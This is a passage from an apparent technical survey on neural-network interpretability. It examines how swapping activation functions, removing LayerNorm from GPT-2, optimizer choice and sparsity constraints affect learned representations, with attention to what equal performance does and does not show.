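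SoLU suppresses the spread-out feature more when a strong single-neuron feature is also present. In (4, 1, 1, 0), the first entry is four times the second. After multiplication by exp(x), it is about 80 times the second, and rescaling the whole vector doesn't change that ratio. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that SoLU creates two tiers of features, with neuron-aligned features dominating whenever they are present and the others mattering mainly when no aligned feature is active.

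They checked this informally on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, as the two-tier account predicts. However, the person sorting knew whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm.

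If the account is right, SoLU with a LayerNorm doesn't prevent superposition, so its good performance can't show that ordinary networks don't use superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, concludes that constraining individual layers may not remove a network's incentive for superposition, and suggests constraining the whole network instead.

### Superposition or scale?

Performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when the LayerNorm allowed it again. Elhage and colleagues call this "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for the superposition hypothesis over its alternatives.

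But they had originally added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make optimization easier. They later came to believe that smuggled features explained at least part of the recovery. The recovery is also consistent with their original reason.

The scale problem could be severe. Softmax weights sum to 1, so in a layer of 3,072 neurons they average 1/3,072. For standard normal random inputs, such a layer's SoLU outputs are typically about 500 times smaller than its GELU outputs would be. The next set of weights therefore receives very small inputs early in training. These inputs are even smaller in wider layers, which might be why larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues also did not tune the training settings for SoLU.

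Multiplying SoLU's output by a fixed constant would help to separate the two explanations. The experimenter would choose one constant for each layer to match GELU's typical scale, and use it for every input. This corrects the average scale but leaves (1, 1, 0, 0) seven times weaker than (4, 0, 0, 0). If performance recovered, scale would be the better explanation, and little of the evidence for superposition would remain. If the penalty persisted, the network would evidently need a rescaling that varies with the input, as the superposition account requires.

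Even then, superposition would not be the only possible explanation. SoLU also weakens features that have their own neurons when several are active at once. A lone input of 4 comes out as 3.8, but four inputs of 4 come out as 1 each. This could hurt the performance of a network with no superposition, and LayerNorm would reduce the effect. With k equally active neurons in a large layer, SoLU makes each output proportional to 1/k, but after LayerNorm each is roughly proportional to 1/√k. A constant multiplier can't distinguish this explanation from superposition, so someone would have to measure how the features are arranged.

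Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and report only its neuron ratings. Comparing this model's loss with and without the LayerNorm would take little extra work. If the LayerNorm also improved the loss substantially here, the recovery would look more like a general benefit to training.

### Rating the neurons

The ratings tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand. Raters, who were among the paper's authors, typically saw 20 passages on which a neuron was strongly active. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. They also judged 60 from the LayerNorm-only model, for a total of 660. They did not know which model a neuron came from.

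In models of up to 40 layers, the share of apparently interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, or roughly from 20 neurons to 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes, or that depth or optimization weakens SoLU's effect. The LayerNorm-only model scored about halfway between its two counterparts, so some of the improvement may not have come from competition between neurons, though this sample was also small.

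The size of the increase also depended on the rater's standards. One of the three raters was less willing to overlook small activations and found a rise from about 20% to 60%, while the other two found a rise from about 40% to 60%.

Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about the method. They had hoped that whether a neuron has one meaning when strongly active would indicate whether it has one meaning in general. Later experiments made them doubt this, particularly for designs such as SoLU that aim to make large activations clean. SoLU pushes other features down into weak activations, which these raters did not examine.

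Model stitching also reveals a difference between SoLU and GELU models. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers through a newly trained linear layer, and the loss measures how well the later layers can use that output. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that early SoLU layers joined to late GELU layers did consistently worse than the reverse, a difference that ordinary benchmarks hardly revealed. But two identical SoLU models also stitched together better than two identical GELU models, so the asymmetry may partly reflect how easily the linear layer trains.

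The premise behind SoLU, that ordinary neurons are a poor unit of analysis, has weakened too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 feed-forward neurons reproduced the model's behavior almost perfectly when all the other feed-forward neurons were held at their average activations. This circuit was as small as those they found with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express activations as combinations of many features, few of them active at once. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the output of the feed-forward module, where no activation function is applied to each unit separately, and circuits there needed about 100 times as many units. Some of these neurons may still be polysemantic, and the test sentences came from simple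 templates.

### Tanh and ReLU arrange the same inputs differently

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, measured how networks with different activation functions arrange their inputs when both kinds do the task well, rather than judging neurons by eye.

The simplest networks had one hidden layer and learned to sort noisy points from four random clusters into two classes, with two clusters in each. After training, a linear classifier could read the class from the hidden layer with either ReLU or tanh. Over 20 simulated networks, other groupings of the clusters, which the networks were not trained to distinguish, became easier to read during training with ReLU and harder with tanh. Tanh networks moved clusters with the same label together, while ReLU networks kept more of the original layout.

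The slopes of the two functions explain this. Gradient descent changes a neuron's input weights in proportion to the slope of its activation function at the current input. ReLU has a slope of 0 below its threshold and 1 above it, so a neuron that responds to only one cluster keeps learning from that cluster but not from the other one in the class. Tanh is steepest near zero and flattens for large positive or negative inputs, so a tanh neuron learns most from clusters it does not yet respond to strongly, and its responses within a class even out.

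Unlike ReLU, tanh flattens at both ends and is symmetric around zero. Either difference might matter here, and Alleman and colleagues tested them separately. When they capped ReLU at 1, which makes it flat at both ends but still asymmetric around zero, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had a modest effect. Most of the difference therefore comes from the flat upper end, which a plain swap of tanh for ReLU could not have shown.

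The same tendency appeared in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and in two image classifiers, although its size varied. It also depends on the task. When the clusters sat at the corners of a square and opposite corners shared a label, neither tanh nor ReLU produced a hidden layer that followed the labels. Heavy noise in the training data made tanh networks more like ReLU ones.

Theoretical work supports this. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study what they call abstraction, which is high when a concept shifts the activations in the same direction in every context. For shape and color, they measure the cosine of the angle between the shift from a red circle to a red square and the shift from a blue circle to a blue square. In their linear networks, labels that treat shape and color independently eventually bring this cosine to 1, whatever the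 inputs look like. With ReLU, it reaches 1 only if the inputs are already orderly enough. With a smooth function shaped like tanh, the result stays close to the linear case. The derivation assumes very wide networks and symmetric data, but it agrees with the experiments.

### Modular addition under five activation functions

Researchers can write down much of what a network learns in modular addition, which makes it easier to see which parts stay the same when the activation function changes. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons to add modulo 97, using ReLU, GELU, tanh, squaring or SiLU (x · sigmoid(x)) as the activation function and three random seeds for each. Average accuracy on unseen sums was between 99.4% and 100% for all five functions.

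In the ReLU networks, most neurons have input weights that form a square wave, switching back and forth between two levels as the number a goes from 0 to 96. The weights for a and b share a frequency, and the phase of the output weights (how far the wave has shifted) is the sum of the two input phases. With GELU, SiLU and squaring, the frequencies and the phase relation stayed almost exactly the same, but the waves were no longer square. The share of input weights near one of the two extreme levels was 0.68 with ReLU and between 0.32 and 0.43 with the others.

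Swaroop also built idealized networks by hand, which suggest why ReLU favors this shape. With 64 neurons, a ReLU network scored 44% with square input waves and 37% with cosines, while a network with squaring as its activation function scored 80% with square waves and 96% with cosines. With 512 neurons, every combination exceeded 99.8%, so the shape matters mostly when there are few neurons.

With tanh, the correlation between the phases predicted by the phase relation and the actual phases was only 0.05, though it rose to 0.97 when Swaroop ignored differences of half a turn. Swaroop infers a somewhat different algorithm and leaves the details for later. But half-turn differences are to be expected, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the sign of a tanh neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but shifts each wave by half a turn.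 The two input shifts add up to a full turn and cancel, while the output shift remains. Whether a tanh neuron obeys the original relation can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of sign.

Another experiment swapped the function in a finished network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network trained with ReLU and then run with other functions, with no further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and the exponential, and fell to about 4% with x and x³. ReLU(x) equals |x|/2 + x/2, so it combines a part that ignores the sign of x with a part that reverses with it. The network needs only the part that ignores the sign. The algebra of squaring shows what that part supplies:

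(cos A + cos B)² = cos² A + cos² B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The term cos(A + B) encodes the answer. Tanh can't produce it from cos A + cos B alone, because flipping the sign of tanh's input only flips the sign of its output, so a tanh network presumably relies on biases or constant offsets. That may be why tanh failed one of Swaroop's tests. Swaroop replaced every weight in the trained networks with an ideal wave of the same frequency and phase and set the biases to zero. Accuracy was at least 99.5% for the other four functions and 0.8% for tanh, which is no better than guessing.

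The same replacement shows that a network's score can be a poor measure of what it has learned. When Swaroop gave 30% of the training examples a wrong answer, ReLU networks scored only 0.4% on unseen sums, but networks rebuilt from their frequencies and phases scored 95.8%. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave chance accuracy, so almost all of the solution was present in the ReLU networks that failed the test.

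### How many components a prediction depends on

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, swapped GELU for ReLU, sigmoid or softplus in language models with the design of the smallest GPT-2. Softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), is a smooth version of ReLU that never reaches zero. Each model has 46,080 components, where a component is one feed-forward neuron or one channel of an attention head. Each component raises or lowers the predicted token's score. Oskin counted how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 90% of the net total, then traced back the components that supply those.

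| Activation | Components for 90% of a prediction | Range across seeds | Full dependency graph | Removals that change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 53 | 45–107 | 736 | 13 |
| Sigmoid | 34 | 9–44 | 99 | 4 |
| Softplus | 36 | 10–28 | 123 | 5 |
| ReLU | 32 | 22–41 | 182 | 5 |

The figures other than the ranges are medians over roughly a hundred predictions. Softplus's median of 36 lies outside its range across seeds, so the two columns may come from slightly different measurements. Sigmoid and softplus matched GELU's perplexity of 19.0 to 19.7, while ReLU was about 10% worse.

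The gap between GELU and the others is large, especially in the full graph, but the activation function was not the only change. The three altered designs also apply a sigmoid to the values that attention gathers, while the GELU model does not. Comparing the three with each other avoids this problem, and their direct counts are nearly equal. The extra sigmoid may also have contributed to ReLU's perplexity, which is surprisingly poor for such a common function.

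The counts also depend heavily on whether the total includes the contributions' signs, because contributions for and against a token mostly cancel. If signs are ignored, reaching 90% of the total takes 23,971 components in the GELU model and 3,133 in the ReLU model.

Oskin also tested how well a neuron's weights predict which tokens activate it most. For the top eight tokens, the overlap beyond chance was 59% with GELU and 78% with sigmoid. For the top 256, it was below chance with GELU and 82% with sigmoid. GELU's output falls as its input rises from large negative values to about −0.75, and about 60% of the inputs in the trained model were in that range. Oskin then applied other functions to the inputs recorded from the GELU model, without changing any weights. Prediction accuracy for the top eight tokens rose from 67% to 96% with softplus and 99% with sigmoid. Much of the apparent gain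 in readability may therefore come from how the function orders its outputs, and the features the network learned could be much the same.

Readability can also improve because a model gets worse. Three of the eight GELU runs failed to converge, and all three scored higher than the five successful runs on a version of this measure. Oskin used perplexity to separate the failed runs from the successful ones before computing any readability score.

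Models with equal perplexity also differed in how often Oskin's edits to them worked. Writing a new association between two tokens into a single feed-forward neuron worked in 32% of attempts with GELU and never with sigmoid or softplus. A sigmoid neuron is always partly active, outputting 0.5 when its input is 0, so the new association also affects unrelated text. Correcting for this effect elsewhere in the layer made some of these edits work.

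### Replacing GELU with the identity in a finished model

Yang and colleagues made a more drastic change by removing a nonlinearity. They proved, under the assumptions of their theory, that passing activations through ReLU or a tanh-like function can't increase abstraction and usually reduces it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations, works better in new contexts when abstraction is high, so they predicted that the change would make concepts easier to read.

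To test this in trained transformers, they replaced GELU with the identity function in the feed-forward module just before the activations they wanted to read, then reran the model without retraining it. In the vision model DINOv3, abstraction for shape improved or held steady at every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, abstraction rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Probes did as well or better for 17 of the 18, gaining about one percentage point on average.

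The proof does not cover GELU, so the result extends the theory somewhat. But the result concerns how easily an outside observer can read a concept. A nonlinearity can make concepts less consistent for a probe even when the model's performance depends on it, as the rise in perplexity after Whipp's linear replacement suggests.

### When the score stays equal and the representation changes

If a difference in representation recurs across seeds and nothing else in the design changed, the activation function caused it. If the networks also perform equally well, the task does not require the original form of representation, although the original network may still have relied on it, as Zhong and colleagues argue about the Clock.

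Swaroop found square waves in ReLU networks. GELU networks reach the same accuracy without them, which suggests that the square shape is unimportant. The ReLU networks give stronger evidence, because their accuracy was still 99.96% when Swaroop replaced the square waves with cosines of the same frequencies and phases.

Equal scores on one test also don't guarantee equal scores on another. Alleman and colleagues' tanh and ReLU networks both learn their labels, but ReLU could do better on a new task that groups the same inputs differently, because it preserves more of the information that the labels leave out. Tanh may do better when the network has to apply the old labels to unfamiliar inputs.

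A representation can change even without a swap, as with the two skull networks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives an extreme example with a ReLU network trained to recognize handwritten digits. Its hidden activations for 1,024 training images could be made to form a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a picture, but it does produce variation between seeds, and the effect of a swap has to be compared against that variation. In Oskin's models, the gap between GELU and sigmoid could have been anything from 1 to 98 components, depending on which two seeds were trained.

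## Changing or removing normalization

When a network trained without normalization performs badly, the obvious explanation is that it was harder to train. Baroni and colleagues avoided this problem by using fine-tuning to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 models that were already trained. Performance barely fell, so they concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling".

### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

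Baroni and colleagues replaced LayerNorm's divisor, each vector's own standard deviation σ, with a constant, the average over all the tokens in a batch:

gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ_avg + bᵢ

Replacing every normalization at once broke the models beyond repair, so they replaced one at a time, with two to six steps of fine-tuning on web text in between. Each step covered about half a million tokens. They started with the feed-forward modules, then moved to the attention modules, and finally replaced the normalization before the output. In GPT-2 Small, the removals ran from step 20 to step 104, and fine-tuning continued to step 300.

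They also added a term to the training loss:

λ · average of (σₜ − σ̂)²

Here σₜ is the standard deviation of token t's vector just before the final normalization, and λ sets the strength of the term. The target σ̂ is the average of σₜ over the batch, excluding the first token and the end-of-text markers, whose vectors are unusually long. The term penalizes differences in scale between token vectors.

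As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned copies that kept LayerNorm, for the same number of steps but without the added term. They measured loss on OpenWebText (the source of the fine-tuning data), The Pile (a broader collection that includes code), and a filtered version of The Pile that excluded sequences containing tokens not found in OpenWebText.

| Model | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | Filtered Pile |
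|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| | fine-tuned | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| | no LayerNorm | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Medium | original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| | fine-tuned | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| | no LayerNorm | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| Large | original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
| | fine-tuned | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| | no LayerNorm | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
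| XL | original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
| | fine-tuned | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| | no LayerNorm | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |

On the filtered Pile, GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm was 0.081 worse than the original, but fine-tuning alone accounted for 0.073 of that. Models without LayerNorm were roughly 0.01 to 0.07 worse than copies fine-tuned with it, on both OpenWebText and the filtered Pile. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate this difference.

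Whether such a gap is small depends on what it is compared with. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024), an earlier version of the experiment on GPT-2 Small, estimated that a difference of 0.05 is about what separates a model with 117 million parameters from one with 93 million. Heimersheim would not expect companies to remove LayerNorm from commercial models if it worsened performance that much.

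The loss of 130 comes from three sequences out of 10,000. The median loss rose only from 1.01 in the original to 1.09. In each of the three sequences, the high losses began when a line break was followed by a form feed, a tab or a second line break, combinations absent from the fine-tuning data. The loss on some later tokens exceeded a million, which requires a gap of about a million between token scores. A final LayerNorm limits the scores by fixing the length of the vector that produces them, so it can protect a model against unusual input. This benefit barely shows in the average loss on ordinary text.

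### What the original used LayerNorm for

The table shows that after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without LayerNorm. The original GPT-2 may still have used LayerNorm, since other parts of the network could have taken over its function during fine-tuning.

Heimersheim notes that GPT-2 Small does not work at all with constant divisors until after some fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the original model used LayerNorm for anything specific, since the unfamiliar scales alone could disrupt the later layers. Better evidence comes from the "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward module. Baroni and colleagues, following Stolfo and colleagues (2024), define these as neurons that write large vectors to the residual stream but shift all token scores by nearly the same amount. Such a neuron can't change which token scores highest, but it can lengthen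 the final vector, which makes LayerNorm shrink everything else in that vector.

For example, suppose a model applies RMSNorm to a vector of two numbers. Token A's score is twice the first number after normalization, token B's score is always 0, and the second number affects neither score directly.

- The vector (2, 0) has a root mean square of 1.41, so A scores 2.83 and gets a probability of 0.94.
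- If a confidence neuron adds 2 to the second number, the root mean square rises to 2. A then scores 2 and gets a probability of 0.88.

With a constant divisor, the neuron would have no effect.

Baroni and colleagues held the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities, fell by over 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed. The neurons in that model still had the same distinctive weights, so an analysis of the weights alone would have identified them as confidence neurons. The effect was also weaker in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning accounts for some of the difference between the original model and the one without LayerNorm.

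GPT-2 Medium therefore uses LayerNorm to moderate its confidence, although this barely affects its loss. The conclusion that LayerNorm plays no substantial role is reasonable if it is about average loss, but wrong if it is about what the original network computes.

Confidence neurons don't fully explain why removing LayerNorm increases loss. When Baroni and colleagues disabled three of them in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to that of the model without LayerNorm, but a loss difference of about 0.06 remained, nearly all of the original gap. The explanation also may not hold for every model size, since disabling the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL shifted its confidence in the opposite direction.

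### Whether the added loss taught a substitute

If every token's vector had the same standard deviation σ, dividing by σ would be the same as dividing by a constant. The added loss term gets smaller as the standard deviations become more equal, so it trains the other weights to produce the even scale that LayerNorm used to provide. The term fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, and Baroni and colleagues saw larger spikes in the main loss before they introduced it.

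A small model trained on the ordinary loss alone, without the added loss term, can apparently still learn to even out its scale as a substitute for normalization. Heimersheim removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small without the term and reached a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control. Baroni and colleagues also saw the first token's unusually long vector shrink to normal size in runs without the term. However, an early protocol without the term failed on larger models.

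Fine-tuning a model with the added term while keeping LayerNorm in place would help settle how much the substitute matters, but this control is missing. If replacing LayerNorm's divisors with constants then did no damage, a uniform scale would be a sufficient substitute. The same control would show how much keeping the scale uniform raises the loss.

In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) explain why the final normalization is especially hard to replace. A network can lower its loss by making its scores larger. If the right token scores 2 and the only other token scores 0, the loss is 0.13. Doubling the scores cuts it to 0.02, although the network has no more information about the text. A final normalization prevents this because lengthening the network's final vector doesn't change the scores. Kanavalau and colleagues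 proved that without this normalization, a small gradient step on the final vector lengthens it whenever the right token already has the highest score.

Kanavalau and colleagues remedy this with a term that pulls the scale toward a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues instead used the current batch average as the target, which discourages differences between tokens but doesn't stop all the vectors from growing together. With the fixed target, Kanavalau and colleagues trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories, gradually fading out every normalization during training. The final losses were 0.8% to 1.8% higher than those of ordinary models. When they removed the final normalization without the term, the scores grew rapidly.

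They also applied the method to GPT-2. Without any normalization, GPT-2 Large matched its control's loss on OpenWebText (2.623 against 2.624). GPT-2 XL was 0.051 behind its control, twice the gap that Baroni and colleagues found, though its loss on The Pile was 2.65 instead of 130. These gaps depend partly on how well the removal procedure works, so they don't reliably measure how much the original model relied on LayerNorm.

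All these networks had normalization for at least part of their training. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) came closer to an architecture ablation by training transformers from scratch without the standard normalization layers. At 1.2 billion parameters, their design and an ordinary transformer both reached a perplexity of 13.9. However, the design scales down each module's output before adding it to the residual stream. It also needs a separate mechanism to stop attention from concentrating on single tokens, because training became unstable without one. In most experiments, this mechanism was itself a normalization, applied to the vectors from which attention computes its scores. The equal perplexity may therefore mean only that other parts of the design served the same function as LayerNorm.

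### Dynamic Tanh

*Transformers without Normalization* introduced a simpler replacement that also works from the start of training. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces every normalization layer, including the final one, with Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

DyT(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · tanh(α · xᵢ) + βᵢ

The parameters α, γ and β are learned during training. The function processes each number separately, without computing a mean or standard deviation. The idea came from plotting the outputs of normalization layers in trained transformers against their inputs, which often gives an S-shaped curve.

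The algebra of RMSNorm makes that shape less surprising. Hold all the numbers in a vector fixed except xᵢ, let c be the sum of the others' squares, and set the gain to 1. Then

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = √n · xᵢ / √(xᵢ² + c)

This is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at ±√n. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives both DyT and a related function, DyISRU, from RMSNorm, and finds that DyISRU is closer than DyT to normalization in how it treats outliers.

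*SCALAR* (2025) reports that transformers with DyT can match or exceed normalized ones, and suggests that normalization may help mainly by squashing large activations. DyT's success shows that a transformer can train well without computing statistics over each token's vector, but not that squashing made normalization useful, because DyT may reach the same performance in a different way. By the same reasoning, the success of GPT-2's constant divisors, which don't squash anything, would show that squashing is unimportant. Both replacements could work if squashing matters mainly during training, but neither result shows what a normalized network uses its normalization for.

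DyT has no shared divisor, so a confidence neuron can't shrink the other numbers by enlarging one. A DyT model must control its confidence another way, if at all. It could still match the loss of a normalized model that relied on confidence neurons, since disabling the strongest ones in GPT-2 Medium changed the loss by only 0.1%.

### Why some residual-stream axes stand out

DyT acts on each coordinate separately, so it gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Almost nothing in an ordinary transformer should do this, yet a few coordinates of the stream regularly take far larger values than the rest. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had extreme values on at least some tokens.

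Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the average squared deviation. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, each would be spread over many coordinates, and the kurtosis of a token's vector would be about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations, so the extreme values lay along particular axes.

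LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the extreme activations, because subtracting the mean and applying a separate gain to each coordinate both depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, so it does not depend on the axes. The loss was the same, and the extreme activations were, if anything, larger.

They then tested whether the cause was rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which also depend on the axes. They trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a module reads from or writes to the stream. The weights next to a rotation can absorb it, so capacity is unchanged. These models reached essentially the same loss, and kurtosis in the stream was about 3. When all modules shared one rotation, the extremes reappeared in the coordinates that the modules worked in, but they almost vanished when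 each read or write had a different rotation. Rounding was therefore an unlikely cause, and the extremes seemed to depend on many layers sharing the same axes.

That left the optimizer, Adam, as the main suspected cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its path depends on the choice of axes. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves them in proportion to (3, 1), while Adam moves both by equal amounts. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves along that axis, which is the direction (3, 1) in the old coordinates.

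*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) demonstrates this with a negative control, on the much simpler task of recovering a matrix from measurements. A general rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, but did not systematically change its accuracy. Reordering the axes and flipping their signs, which should not affect Adam, changed its solution by no more than rounding error. Neither transformation affected gradient descent.

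Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam by ruling out other causes, but did not train a model with another optimizer. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution) exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD.

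A larger set of experiments complicates the conclusion that normalization isn't responsible. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) varied both the optimizer and the normalization in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. It also introduced OrthoAdam, which runs Adam's calculations in randomly rotated coordinates.

| Optimizer | Normalization | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
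| Adam | LayerNorm | 245 | 26.5 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single gain | 140 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | RMSNorm, single gain | 5 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | 3 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

With ordinary Adam, most of the kurtosis remains even when the normalization doesn't depend on the axes, much as Elhage and colleagues found. But with OrthoAdam, an axis-dependent normalization brings the extreme values back. Apparently either Adam or an axis-dependent normalization can produce them, so removing one while the other remains can't show that the one removed is harmless. Perplexity wouldn't have revealed this, since the Adam and OrthoAdam models all scored between 26.5 and 26.8.

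The softmax is a third influence on kurtosis. All six models used a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little weight to every token. With the ordinary softmax, a model trained with OrthoAdam and a single gain had a kurtosis of 323. In longer runs by Kaul and colleagues, most of this effect was at the first token.

He and colleagues found that every type of normalization they tried produced extremes when they trained with Adam, even one with no gains or other trainable parameters. Their design without standard normalization largely avoided the extremes. At 7 billion parameters, its kurtosis peaked below 10, against more than 600 for an ordinary transformer with nearly the same loss. They define kurtosis differently, with a minimum of 1, so these figures aren't comparable with the others. Running the optimizer in rotated coordinates also reduced the extremes, with normalization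 still in place. He and colleagues therefore attribute the extremes to the interaction between normalization and optimizers like Adam. Other parts of their design may account for some of the improvement, because scaling down the modules' outputs reduced the extremes in an ordinary transformer too.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that transformers don't need a privileged basis to train well, because the rotated models had equal loss. That may be true of the residual stream but not of every set of weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating the parameters layer by layer made Adam perform worse on transformers, though not on the image classifier ResNet-50.

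Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, studied whether separately trained networks settle on the same axes. They copied the early layers of one network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start. This made the neurons of the two networks correspond more closely. To find out whether a linear residual stream was responsible, they removed the nonlinearity that ResNet-20, a small image classifier, normally applies after each addition to its stream. This made little difference to the correspondence. The result is evidence against a linear residual stream as the explanation for shared axes, but the experiment didn't test normalization or explain extreme values.

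Brown and colleagues also showed that axes can matter without Adam. In an image classifier trained with SGD, they rotated a layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer, and retrained the later ones. When they did this to successive layers, accuracy fell about as much as if those layers had kept random weights. The later layers could not undo the rotation because the activation function had already acted on the rotated values.

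Knowing why extreme values line up with the axes doesn't tell us what, if anything, they represent. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the extreme coordinates are a by-product of the optimizer and don't correspond to any meaningful feature, since the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, notes that earlier work had described the unusual statistics of these axes but hadn't identified a function for them. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with these axes, but give no details.

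## Sparsity constraints and changed capacity

A researcher can restrict how a network uses its parts instead of removing any of them. If the network performs as well under the restriction, that does not by itself show that the original network's representation already had the restricted form.

| Constraint | What it forbids | Tempting conclusion if performance survives |
|---|---|---|
| Few nonzero weights | connecting a neuron to more than a few others | the original computed with small, separate circuits |
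| Few active neurons | spreading the work for one input over many neurons | the original's representation was sparse |
| A narrow layer | storing more independent numbers than the layer has neurons | the original's representation was low-dimensional |
| A limited view of the input | combining distant parts of the input | the original's representation was local |

Sparse weights mean that neurons have few connections, and sparse activations mean that neurons rarely respond. Either can occur without the other. Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that setting most weights to zero is a straightforward way to ensure that the interactions inside a network are sparse, but that training then takes a lot of compute.

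None of the conclusions in the last column follows from performance alone. A weight-sparse network is an ordinary network with most of its weights set to zero, so if it performs well, the ordinary design could have solved the task the same way. But training an ordinary network may produce a different solution. In modular addition, for example, the Pizza algorithm works, but according to Zhong and colleagues, the networks with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm.

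### BagNets: classifying images from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 1×1 filters. Each unit in the top layer of the resulting BagNet depends on only a square patch of the 224×224 image, with sides of 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network scores every patch for every class and averages the scores, so it can't use the patches' relative positions.

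With 17-pixel patches, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 80.5% of images, about as often as for AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image, this rose to 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, an ordinary network.

These accuracies show that local features are nearly sufficient for this task. To find out whether ordinary networks also rely on them, Brendel and Bethge ran further tests:

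- They correlated the class scores of BagNets with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 for the three patch sizes.
- They compared accuracy class by class, and found that BagNets and ordinary networks mostly struggled with the same classes.
- They scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves local texture but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images hard to recognize.
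- They masked separate parts of an image one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, if masking a cat's ear lowers the score for "cat" by 2 and masking its distant tail lowers it by 1, masking both lowers it by exactly 3. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks did not.
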